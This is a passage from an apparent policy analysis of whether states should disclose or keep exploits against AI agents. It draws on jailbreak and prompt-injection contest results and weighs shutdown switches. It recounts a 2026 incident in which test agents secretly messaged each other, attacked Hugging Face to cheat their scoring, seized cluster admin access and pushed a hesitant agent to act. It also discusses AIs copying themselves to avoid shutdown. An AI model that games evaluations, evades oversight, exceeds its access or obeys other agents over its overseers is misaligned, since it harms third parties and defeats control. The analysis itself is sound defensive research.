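Abecassis also doubts there would be time to respond, because a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, only an exploit the state already holds would be useful, so the most damaging objection to MAIM is also an argument for keeping a stockpile.

### Could sabotage lead to war?

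*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how the arrangement might break down if AI projects become very hard to hack. The only threat left would be a missile strike, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. This is an argument against disclosure, because every flaw a government reports makes some AI project harder to sabotage covertly, and a government that can no longer sabotage covertly may resort to open attack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves advise states not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

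But a project left vulnerable to sabotage is also vulnerable to criminals who want to steal the model, and the theft of a model with superhuman hacking ability is one of the main outcomes that the strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant to prevent. A state that discovers a foreign exploit in its training cluster also can't know whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage, and in a crisis it may assume sabotage.

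Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja see it as self-defence, because the state that bids for total dominance is the one coercing others. Either description could fit the same attack, depending on whether the target was close to superintelligence, which the attacker may not know.

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer preparing for advanced AI to threatening those who build it. They favour making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Developers need to hear about flaws in their systems to build this resilience, which is a reason to disclose exploits.

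### Stopping an AI that nobody controls

Keeping an exploit to stop a runaway AI in an emergency avoids the paradox of the secret deterrent, because the AI doesn't need to know about the exploit in advance, and it is better if it doesn't. A precise tool also looks more attractive because the alternatives are terrible.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options that a state could in principle carry out alone and quickly against an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. The state could set off nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse destroyed electronics below, try to shut down the global internet, or release a specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper found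 none of them reliable and expected severe collateral damage. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" too readily. According to the article, current models already run in several data centres, and an AI trying to avoid shutdown would copy itself to any server it could reach.

A short piece of text that halted every copy of the AI and nothing else would be far better than a nuclear explosion. How often a government would need such a text depends on where the AI is running.

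| Where the AI runs | Ordinary way to stop it | What a secret exploit could add |
|---|---|---|
| On a domestic developer's machines | An order to the developer | Little, unless the staff have lost control of the machines |
| On a friendly country's machines | A request to its government | A few hours, if the answer is slow |
| On a hostile state's machines | Negotiation or other sabotage | Possibly a lot |
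| On stolen or downloaded copies | Finding the machines and disconnecting them | Possibly a lot, if the copies still share the flaw |

The first row covers most of today's leading models. Anthropic, for example, switched off Claude Fable 5 worldwide less than five hours after the Commerce Department sent its order about the model. The last row is still mostly hypothetical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed agents inside four leading companies in February and March 2026. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments of themselves but could not make these robust against people actively trying to shut them down, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Newer models may be better at this.

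A government would also have to identify the AI it was fighting, because an exploit written for one company's model is useless until somebody knows that the attacker is running on that model. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the American president during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had no known motives and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

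### What stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of agents escaped their developer's control for several days. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had deliberately turned off some safeguards. It meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

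Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat. The attack was unnecessary, because the scoring would have accepted the answers they had already worked out.

The table shows who interrupted them, and with what result.

| Date | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
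| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the server that carried the messages offline and rebuilt it | The messages disappeared, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to communicate |
| 12 July | Unknown; METR suspects an outside process | Many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face revoked stolen credentials and shut the intruders out | The remaining agents lost access to its systems |
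| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the test and cut off network access | The agents could no longer continue inside OpenAI's own network |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives, then halted their training | One little-used version ran until 29 July |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes ordinary defensive work against an attack by AI agents. The company closed the holes in its own software, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It didn't need a secret flaw in the agents to do this, and it didn't know which model had attacked it.

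OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time because they ran on its computers, but it did not understand what they were doing. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided the test could continue. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI connected its agents to the attack after it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

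A government stockpile of agent exploits would probably not have helped. The government would not have known whose agents these were, and the model behind most of them was only available inside OpenAI, so no outside agency could have tested an exploit on it without breaking in. An exploit for GPT-5.6 Sol might also have worked on the research model, but an agency could not have known that in advance.

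However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents, a weakness someone could have exploited. When one agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, some waited for permission. A false order to stop, posted in the right place, might have halted part of the attack, though one agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. Messages could also push agents to act. When one agent hesitated because it thought an action was unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. An enemy who found the messages could have tried to take command of hundreds of agents already inside another company's network.

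A secret jailbreak might have helped the victim, Hugging Face, analyse the attack. When the company tried to do this with leading hosted models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. But defenders can get this kind of help without a stockpile if developers give vetted security teams access in advance or the teams keep a capable open-weight model ready.

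The incident is an easy test in one respect, because the agents depended on OpenAI's hardware and were trying to pass an exam. An AI that had copied itself to other people's machines would be much harder to stop. METR's findings are also limited because it does not know what happened on 12 July, which may have weakened the attack more than anything else, and because it had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records.

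### A brake that an enemy can also use

An exploit often stops an agent by getting it to obey an outsider, and an agent that obeys "stop" may also obey "send me the files". If thieves stole such an exploit, they could use it to seize the agents it was meant to stop. Other exploits can only stop an agent, such as the mention of nuclear weapons that Russia-aligned hackers put in their malware. An equities board should treat the two kinds differently because a stop-only exploit is safer to keep, although an enemy could still use a stolen one to switch off a hospital's assistant or a network's defences at the start of a war.

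The exploit may also no longer work when it is needed. If an exploit has a 60 per cent chance of surviving each new version of a model, and the developer releases four versions a year, the chance that it still works after a year is 13 per cent. The agency therefore has to keep testing it. Testing may reveal the exploit to the developer unless the agency has its own copy of the model, which a hostile state is unlikely to provide. An AI that had changed its own software or retrained itself might no longer have the flaw.

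The rule derived from EternalBlue can take these doubts into account if the exploit's value as a brake is added to v, the yearly value of the intelligence. All the figures are invented. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an AI disaster that would cost 10 trillion dollars, an expected loss of 10 billion dollars a year. If the exploit has a 10 per cent chance of working and would then prevent a tenth of the total damage, on top of what other measures could prevent, it is worth 100 million dollars a year as a brake. That is less than the 260 million needed to justify keeping a flaw in a system used everywhere. If the chance of working and the share of damage prevented are both 50 per cent, the brake is worth 2.5 billion a year, and keeping the exploit looks sensible.

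But the 260 million threshold is based on a stolen exploit doing 10 billion dollars of damage. If thieves could use it to take over agents everywhere and the damage came to 100 billion, the threshold would be almost 3 billion, and even the better brake would not be worth keeping. A dangerous enough AI increases both the value of the brake and the harm from its theft, so the size of the disaster alone cannot determine whether to keep it. Agents that share a model could also all fail together, which makes it harder to put an upper limit on the harm.

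### An off-switch that everyone knows about

A government could instead agree openly with developers on how to shut their AI down. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposes this for AI agents that private companies may use in hacking operations for the American government. Before testing begins, developers would build in ways to constrain the agents or shut them down. Operators would be trained to use these controls. OpenAI is already developing tools to halt its tests by type of agent or task, and to shut down automatically if on-call staff don't respond quickly to an alert.

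A shutdown switch, unlike an exploit, does not depend on an unnoticed flaw, so its design can be public as long as its keys stay secret. The developer might stop an agent only on receiving a digitally signed command, with one signing key held by the company and another by a government agency. The two could practise using the switch every month. A switch outside the model, in the network, the power supply or the chips, also keeps working when the developer releases a new version.

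A declared switch can also deter, since a rival can inspect it without being able to disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, chips that disable themselves and declared backdoors in model weights. With a joint off-switch, two states might each hold a key that could halt the other's most advanced training run. A declared backdoor seems the least attractive option because it leaves a deliberate weakness in the model that thieves could look for.

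Open switches also have weaknesses. A government could use one against a company it disliked, as Senator Warner suspected in the Fable 5 case. Agents that take over the computer systems around them might disable the switch. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, so they could have disabled a switch that ran on it. The switch would have to run on separate systems that the agents could not control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove a switch built into the software. Above all, a hostile state may refuse to install a switch, or install one that doesn't work.

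### Would telling only the developer keep the brake?

Publicly disclosing an exploit would probably make it useless for stopping a dangerous AI, and might teach future models about it. The agents in July had read the published paper on their test and planned around it. Reporting the exploit privately to the developer carries less of this risk, as long as the developer keeps the report out of training data and out of systems that its agents can search.

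If the developer is domestic, reporting an exploit privately could give the state a better way to stop a dangerous AI. Suppose an agency finds a sequence of text that reliably makes a company's agents halt. It tells the company, which adds a shutdown command that does the same job but requires a signature, then closes the original flaw once the command has passed its tests. The agency loses its secret exploit, but the country can still stop the agents after the next update. If the flaw also let outsiders take over the agents, the company should close it at once and build the shutdown command afterwards, because other people may find the flaw in the meantime.

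If the developer can't fully repair the flaw, the agency will keep some of its ability to stop the agents even after reporting the flaw, so it may give up less than it fears. But the developer should not deliberately leave a repairable flaw open to preserve its own ability to stop the agents, because customers would remain exposed to others who could use the flaw to stop their agents.

Private disclosure fails when the developer is part of the danger. A company secretly running a reckless project for a hostile government would remove the flaw, and as in the two-state game, an agency has little reason to help it. The agency then has good reason to keep the exploit, preferably a stop-only one that does not work on the models its own country and allies use. It would have to recheck this with every new version and report the exploit if it began to work on those models. It should also decide in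 advance who may use the exploit and on what evidence, because it might otherwise shut down a rival's hospital system, believing it was stopping a superintelligence.

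## Does withholding an agent exploit carry a different catastrophic risk?

A state might keep an exploit because it could stop a disaster, but keeping it could also cause one if someone else steals it or finds the same method. EternalBlue shows how much damage an ordinary software exploit can do after a leak, though an agent exploit might do more or less.

Withholding most agent exploits carries much the same risk as withholding a flaw in a mail server, which is that somebody else finds it and reads private data. A few exploits could get an agent to help with weapons or give one attacker control of thousands of agents, and these carry a catastrophic risk that ordinary flaws rarely do. Withholding an exploit adds only the harm that a report would have prevented, so if the developer couldn't have repaired the flaw, withholding even a very dangerous exploit may make little difference.

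| Feature | Ordinary software flaw | Agent exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Usually three to four months, after which users have to install the patch | From a day to eight months for hosted products, with nothing to install; some downloaded copies never get a repair |
| Does repair remove the whole class of flaw? | No, but it usually closes that flaw for good | No, and attackers can often get around it by rewording |
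| Rediscovery | Roughly 6 to 14 per cent a year in older data, and probably rising | No yearly figure exists; tests suggest it is high for weakly defended models |
| Systems affected at once | Machines that run the same software | Products built on the same model, and often on other companies' models |
| What the attacker gains | Control of a machine and access to its data | The agent's access, or abilities the attacker did not have |
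| Visibility of use | Traces on the victim's network | Little for the victim; a lot for the developer, but only if it hosts the model |

### Faster repairs that fix less

Makers of ordinary software are not getting faster at fixing it. *SoK* (2026), a study of how language models have changed the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only 28 fixes.

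Software distributors can ship a fix quickly once it exists, but users often take months to install it. Linux distributions, which package software for their users, shipped fixes for the flaws found through Project Glasswing within a median of one day, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

The developer of a hosted agent avoids that last delay because it can update the agent for every customer at once. When Anthropic improved the safeguards of its browser agent, the success rate of Anthropic's simulated attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 7.6 to 1.4 per cent. That is a reduction of about four-fifths, although real attackers will adapt to the change.

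How far such repairs reach is less certain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's test of leading models, compared two versions of xAI's Grok. None of the biology jailbreaks that an expert had found for the older version worked as a universal jailbreak on the newer one, but the newer version was as weak or weaker in the other four fields. Because Timm and colleagues expect developers to block the exact text of well-known jailbreaks, the researchers adapted the underlying mechanisms instead. More training does not always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

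A flaw that many companies share can remain unfixed at some of them for a long time. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers what people are discussing with a model from patterns in their encrypted traffic. The researchers began warning 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had responded by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix the problem, and several hadn't answered by November despite repeated messages.

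Defences against prompt injection have improved. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a benchmark in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against its predecessor and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack worked on Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios.

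Schneier still considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, all through the same underlying flaw.

Even a very low success rate may be enough for a spy, who may need access to only one mailbox. In the benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time. If real attacks worked as often, an intelligence service that sent one hidden paragraph to each of 500 employees in a ministry would expect about one success.

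### Rediscovery and the NOBUS claim

The best evidence on how widely agent exploits work comes from two public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses the first, the 2025 Gray Swan contest. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. When the organisers reused the best attacks, most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. Some attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest.

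*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that contest, put the transfer rate between models at 15 to 50 per cent, depending on the model. In one case, contestants could reuse a short text by changing only the harmful task in it. The text made three of Google's models break their rules in about half of the scenarios, and models from Meta and Cohere break theirs in a third.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its answer to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

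The organisers then tried a selection of successful attacks on all the models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry.

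These results weaken any claim that an exploit is NOBUS ("nobody but us"). If an agency holds an exploit against a weak model, attackers with little skill can probably find one too. An exploit against the strongest model is harder to find, but it probably also works on the models that the country's own hospitals and ministries use. Anyone else who finds it could then attack all of them.

A country whose companies make the strongest models can withhold an exploit that works on a weak foreign model with little fear that the same text will work on its own. The exploit isn't NOBUS, because others may well have it, but the danger falls mostly on foreigners. A country with weaker models takes a greater risk, since anything it finds against its rival's best model is likely to work on its own models too.

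The contest figures have limits. Contestants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually wouldn't have. Some also adapted a method from one model to the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. All the models are at least a generation old, and the strongest ones have improved since.

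#### Do different people find the same exploit?

Transfer shows how many systems one exploit can compromise, but an agency also needs to know how likely someone else is to find the same exploit. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across scenarios and on several models. Nine of the 464 contestants contributed to one group, but each of the other four came from a single person. This is some evidence that a particular exploit can stay secret. However, five groups are a small sample, and two people can find the same weakness but word their attacks quite differently.

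FAR.AI's tests suggest that finding a working jailbreak is easy when safeguards are weak. Timm and colleagues made 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known tricks at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. The researchers counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemistry or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
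|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

At these rates, somebody who tried 50 random combinations would have a 96 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and a 60 per cent chance for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert did best in the same fields as the random search. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise strengthened attacks on the same weak points but did not uncover different ones. A government laboratory with excellent staff may therefore be withholding exploits that an amateur could find with a script.

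FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, so the other two models may still be breakable despite their zeros. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute has also broken every model it tested. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work there, Davies reports that the time needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

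An agency might therefore have an exploit against the best-defended models to itself for a while. But seven hours of expert work is a much lower barrier than Hayden's four acres of supercomputers, and a rival intelligence service can manage it.

#### Many flaws or one flaw many times?

In the second contest, successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. If the attacks all exploited different flaws, an agency could argue that reporting one protects nobody for long. Ablon and Bogart considered this argument, among others, for stockpiling software exploits.

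But Zorz warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same prompt injection thousands of times. An agency with 1,000 working attack prompts might then have only a few different flaws. Other people would be likely to find those flaws too, and fixing the mechanism the prompts share would protect many more users than filtering out one prompt. An agency should therefore group its exploits by mechanism before it estimates how likely others are to find them or how much reporting them would help.

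AI is probably raising the rate at which vulnerabilities are rediscovered in ordinary software too, as *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues, so the difference in this rate between agents and other software may shrink.

### Ten thousand agents with one flaw

Transfer also changes how losses are distributed. Suppose that 10,000 organisations each run a different system, and that each system has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. Attackers then compromise an average of ten a year. Suppose instead that all 10,000 run copies of one model with a shared flaw, and that there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that an attacker finds the flaw and uses it everywhere. The average is still ten, but the attacker compromises either none or all 10,000.

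| | Separate systems | Copies with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost | 10 | 10 |
| Typical year | About 10 lost | None lost |
| Chance of losing more than 30 | Less than one in a million | One in 1,000 |
| Chance of losing all 10,000 | Practically zero | One in 1,000 |

The cost per system usually rises when many fail together, so even a government that cares only about average losses should worry more about a shared flaw than about separate flaws that cause the same number of failures on average. A hospital whose scheduling agent stops working can send patients to the next hospital, unless the agent there has stopped too. Suppose each failure costs $1 million when it happens alone and $10 million when all 10,000 systems fail at once. The average yearly loss is then $10 million for separate systems and $100 million for the shared flaw.

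The shared flaw also gives little warning. There is a 99 per cent chance that ten years will pass without incident, so an agency can't learn much from the lack of incidents so far. With separate systems, the yearly losses would show roughly how large the risk is.

None of this is unique to AI. Windows was also a shared target, as WannaCry showed. A hosted model is arguably safer than Windows was because its developer can change it centrally. Microsoft could not make hospitals install a patch, but Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone within hours.

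This reply is good for attacks that unfold over days but weaker for faster ones. A worm like SQL Slammer can spread in minutes, and an attacker could email thousands of agents within an hour. The developer also has to notice the attack before stopping it. And if the only quick remedy is to switch the model off, customers lose their agents anyway.

EternalBlue also affected only Windows, so an organisation could limit the damage by running some of its computers on another system. Running agents on models from different companies may not help much, because the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked about half the time or more on most models from other companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warned of "correlated failures across different AI systems" for the same reason.

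The example exaggerates how similar agents are. Two companies may use the same model with different tools, permissions and filters, and a paragraph that gets one agent to send files won't work on another that can't send any. An attack that works once may also fail on a second try. An attacker would probably compromise a large fraction of the 10,000 agents, but even 3,000 at once is very different from ten.

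### Leaked data, weapons help and control of many agents

The harm a leaked exploit could do depends mainly on what it gives the attacker. EchoLeak and the hypothetical attack on an office agent expose data. The harm can be serious, especially if the data concern informants or military plans, but it is roughly limited by what the agent can read. Victims can also reduce later losses by changing passwords or restricting the agent. An equities board can treat such a flaw much like one in a mail server.

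The harm from a jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons has no comparable limit. It can endanger people who don't use AI, and the developer cannot take back instructions that somebody has already copied. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with explosives and planning attacks. FAR.AI's counts don't show how useful such help would be, because its researchers did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

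How much a state adds to this danger by keeping a jailbreak secret depends on what alternatives attackers have. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another. It estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if the tools can find one for those models at all. These are search costs, not market prices.

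A state that conceals one jailbreak of Grok 4.5 is therefore concealing one of several hundred, and reporting it alone would hardly make anyone safer. Reporting the pattern behind the jailbreaks would do more good. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence, so the developer could close many of them by adding filters its competitors already use.

A jailbreak of the best-defended model is more dangerous to conceal, provided that the model can do something the weaker ones can't. Davies found that the strength of safeguards also varies by subject. His team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. An exploit that gets past the biology safeguards may be one of very few, so reporting it would remove a larger share of the danger.

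An exploit that gives an attacker control of many agents at once combines the other two kinds of risk, because the attacker can both access data and use agents already inside other people's networks. The Hugging Face incident suggested that one message might direct many agents. The potential harm depends on what the agents are allowed to do, so an attacker would gain little if most could only draft emails.

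But agents' permissions are likely to grow. If a government keeps a design weakness secret for three years, the risk depends on what agents will be allowed to do by then as well as what they are allowed to do now. If the harm from a leak doubles every year, it will be eight times as large after three years. This is another reason to review retained exploits often, and for agents a year between reviews is probably too long.

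Late detection is more useful against data theft than against the spread of weapons knowledge. If a stolen prompt injection copies a company's files for a week before the developer notices, the company can still protect next week's files. If somebody has used a jailbreak to learn how to make a weapon, the developer can ban the account and alert the police but can't take back the instructions. When a model has been downloaded, the developer can't see either kind of misuse.

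### Agent values in the decision rule

By the rule derived from EternalBlue, a state should keep an exploit only if v > a·f·H − D·S, where v is the exploit's yearly intelligence value, a is the yearly chance that an adversary gets it, H is the later harm, f is the share of that harm that disclosure removes, and D is the one-off harm from releasing a repair. For a hosted agent, D is close to zero because the repair is made on the developer's own servers, which gives attackers little to study. The state should then keep the exploit only if v exceeds roughly a·f·H.

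The cases below are invented, with money in millions of US dollars.

| Illustrative case | a | f | H | Retain only if v exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden paragraph makes an office agent leak files | 50% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 250 a year |
| The same, but others seldom find the flaw | 6% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 30 a year |
| The same as the first row, but attackers soon get around the repair | 50% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 50 a year |
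| One message controls agents in many companies, and repair is poor | 50% | 0.1 | 100,000 | 5,000 a year |

Fast rediscovery favours disclosure, because raising a from 6 to 50 per cent makes the threshold about eight times higher. Poor repair favours withholding, because a report then removes less of the harm, and it cuts the threshold from 250 million to 50 million dollars. Agent exploits often combine the two, so the effects partly cancel out. The third row's threshold is well below the 260 million dollars calculated for a Windows flaw, so by this rule it can be easier to justify withholding an ordinary prompt injection than it was to justify withholding EternalBlue.

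Even so, few single exploits would qualify. The access used as an example for the exploit market is worth $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is far below every threshold in the table. An agency would need an exceptional target, or one whose agent nobody else uses.

The government can also raise f by warning offices to restrict their agents, even if the repair doesn't improve. A state that treats f as fixed will therefore underestimate the case for disclosure.

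Healey's figures suggest that attacks on ordinary software now follow disclosure much sooner than they used to, but *SoK* finds no noticeable shortening of that delay in the US government's catalogue of flaws with reliable evidence of attacks. If *SoK* is right, D for ordinary software has not grown as much as Healey's figures suggest, and agents have less of an advantage on this point.

#### When the average stops being useful

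The rule works only if H is a number that officials can estimate. Suppose a stolen exploit has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and damage ten times as large is always a fifth as likely. A $1 billion disaster then adds $100 million to the average harm, a $10 billion disaster adds $200 million and a $100 billion disaster adds $400 million, for a total of $700 million.

If an official also counts disasters of one trillion and ten trillion dollars, the average is 3.1 billion dollars. More than half of that comes from the ten-trillion-dollar disaster, which has a 0.016 per cent chance of happening. Nobody has data that could distinguish that chance from 0.001 per cent. The average also keeps growing as the official adds larger disasters, so the rule can support either decision, depending on the largest disaster the official includes.

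A government could instead set a limit on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the limit is a one-in-100,000 chance each year that an exploit it holds helps cause a mass-casualty attack. If an adversary has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting the exploit, and one adversary in 1,000 would then succeed in using it for such an attack, the annual chance is one in 10,000. That is ten times the limit, however valuable the intelligence gained from the exploit is. These numbers are also guesses, but officials can usually tell whether a risk is far above a limit even if they can't calculate the average harm.

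Here too, a poor repair limits what disclosure achieves. If reporting the jailbreak removes only a tenth of the danger, the chance falls from 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000, and the developer would also have to restrict who can use the dangerous ability, or withdraw it, to meet the limit. Even that small reduction is worth having, because a state with strong models of its own gains almost nothing from keeping the jailbreak secret. The developer also can't consider restrictions if it doesn't know about the problem.

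The same uncertainty affects the argument for keeping an exploit as a brake, because nobody can estimate the value of an exploit that might stop an AI disaster. If officials ignore the average when they count the harm, they can't rely on it for the benefit. They have to ask which disaster each exploit would make more likely. An exploit that can only stop an agent adds little to the danger from weapons, whereas a jailbreak that gets an agent to help with weapons does nothing to stop a runaway AI.

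### Are these ordinary flaws under a new name?

Before today's agents existed, security researchers disagreed about how much AI flaws differed from traditional software flaws. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, listed four differences: patches were often partial and expensive, many systems were inherently vulnerable, a flaw might affect only one user's version of a model, and published attacks tended to be too unreliable to use in practice.

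Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) drew on a workshop of experts from industry, universities and government for a second CSET report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. They listed similar differences but did not regard AI vulnerabilities as "different in kind" from others. They recommended that organisations try to extend existing security processes before building new ones.

Two of the differences Lohn and Hoffman described apply less well today. They wrote mostly about image classifiers and models that adapt to one user, whereas today's frontier agents share a few models, and attacks in the contests spread across them. Attacks now also happen outside the laboratory, as the Claude Code campaign showed. But the prediction that repairs would be slow and imperfect still holds, and Musser and colleagues were right that developers would leave systems with known flaws online.

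A sceptic can find a precedent for almost every row of the comparison table. Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer chips that became public in 2018, took a long time to repair, and the repairs made computers slower. Microsoft had ended routine support for Windows XP years before the WannaCry attack. Programmers still make the mistakes that allow SQL injection, decades after they learned how to prevent it. The sceptic concludes that an equities board needs better technical advice to judge an agent exploit, but not a separate procedure.

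The sceptic is mostly right about flaws that expose data. Agents make rediscovery faster, repair less complete and failures more widespread, but a board can account for all of that in the questions it already asks. The comparison with software exploits fails when an agent exploit gives its holder a dangerous ability, such as knowing how to make a pathogen, which EternalBlue could not give attackers. That problem is more like controlling dangerous scientific knowledge than repairing software, and few of the charter's questions were written for it.

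Treating agent exploits as ordinary flaws could also lead states to withhold them wrongly. Lohn and Hoffman note that Britain does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees "no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability in inherently vulnerable software". That may be sensible for an abandoned program, but the NCSC itself describes language models as inherently confusable, so British officials could apply the same reasoning to almost any prompt injection and never report one. When the maker can't fully repair a flaw, Lohn and Hoffman recommend that whoever finds it tell users as well as the maker, since users can still decide what the system is allowed to access.
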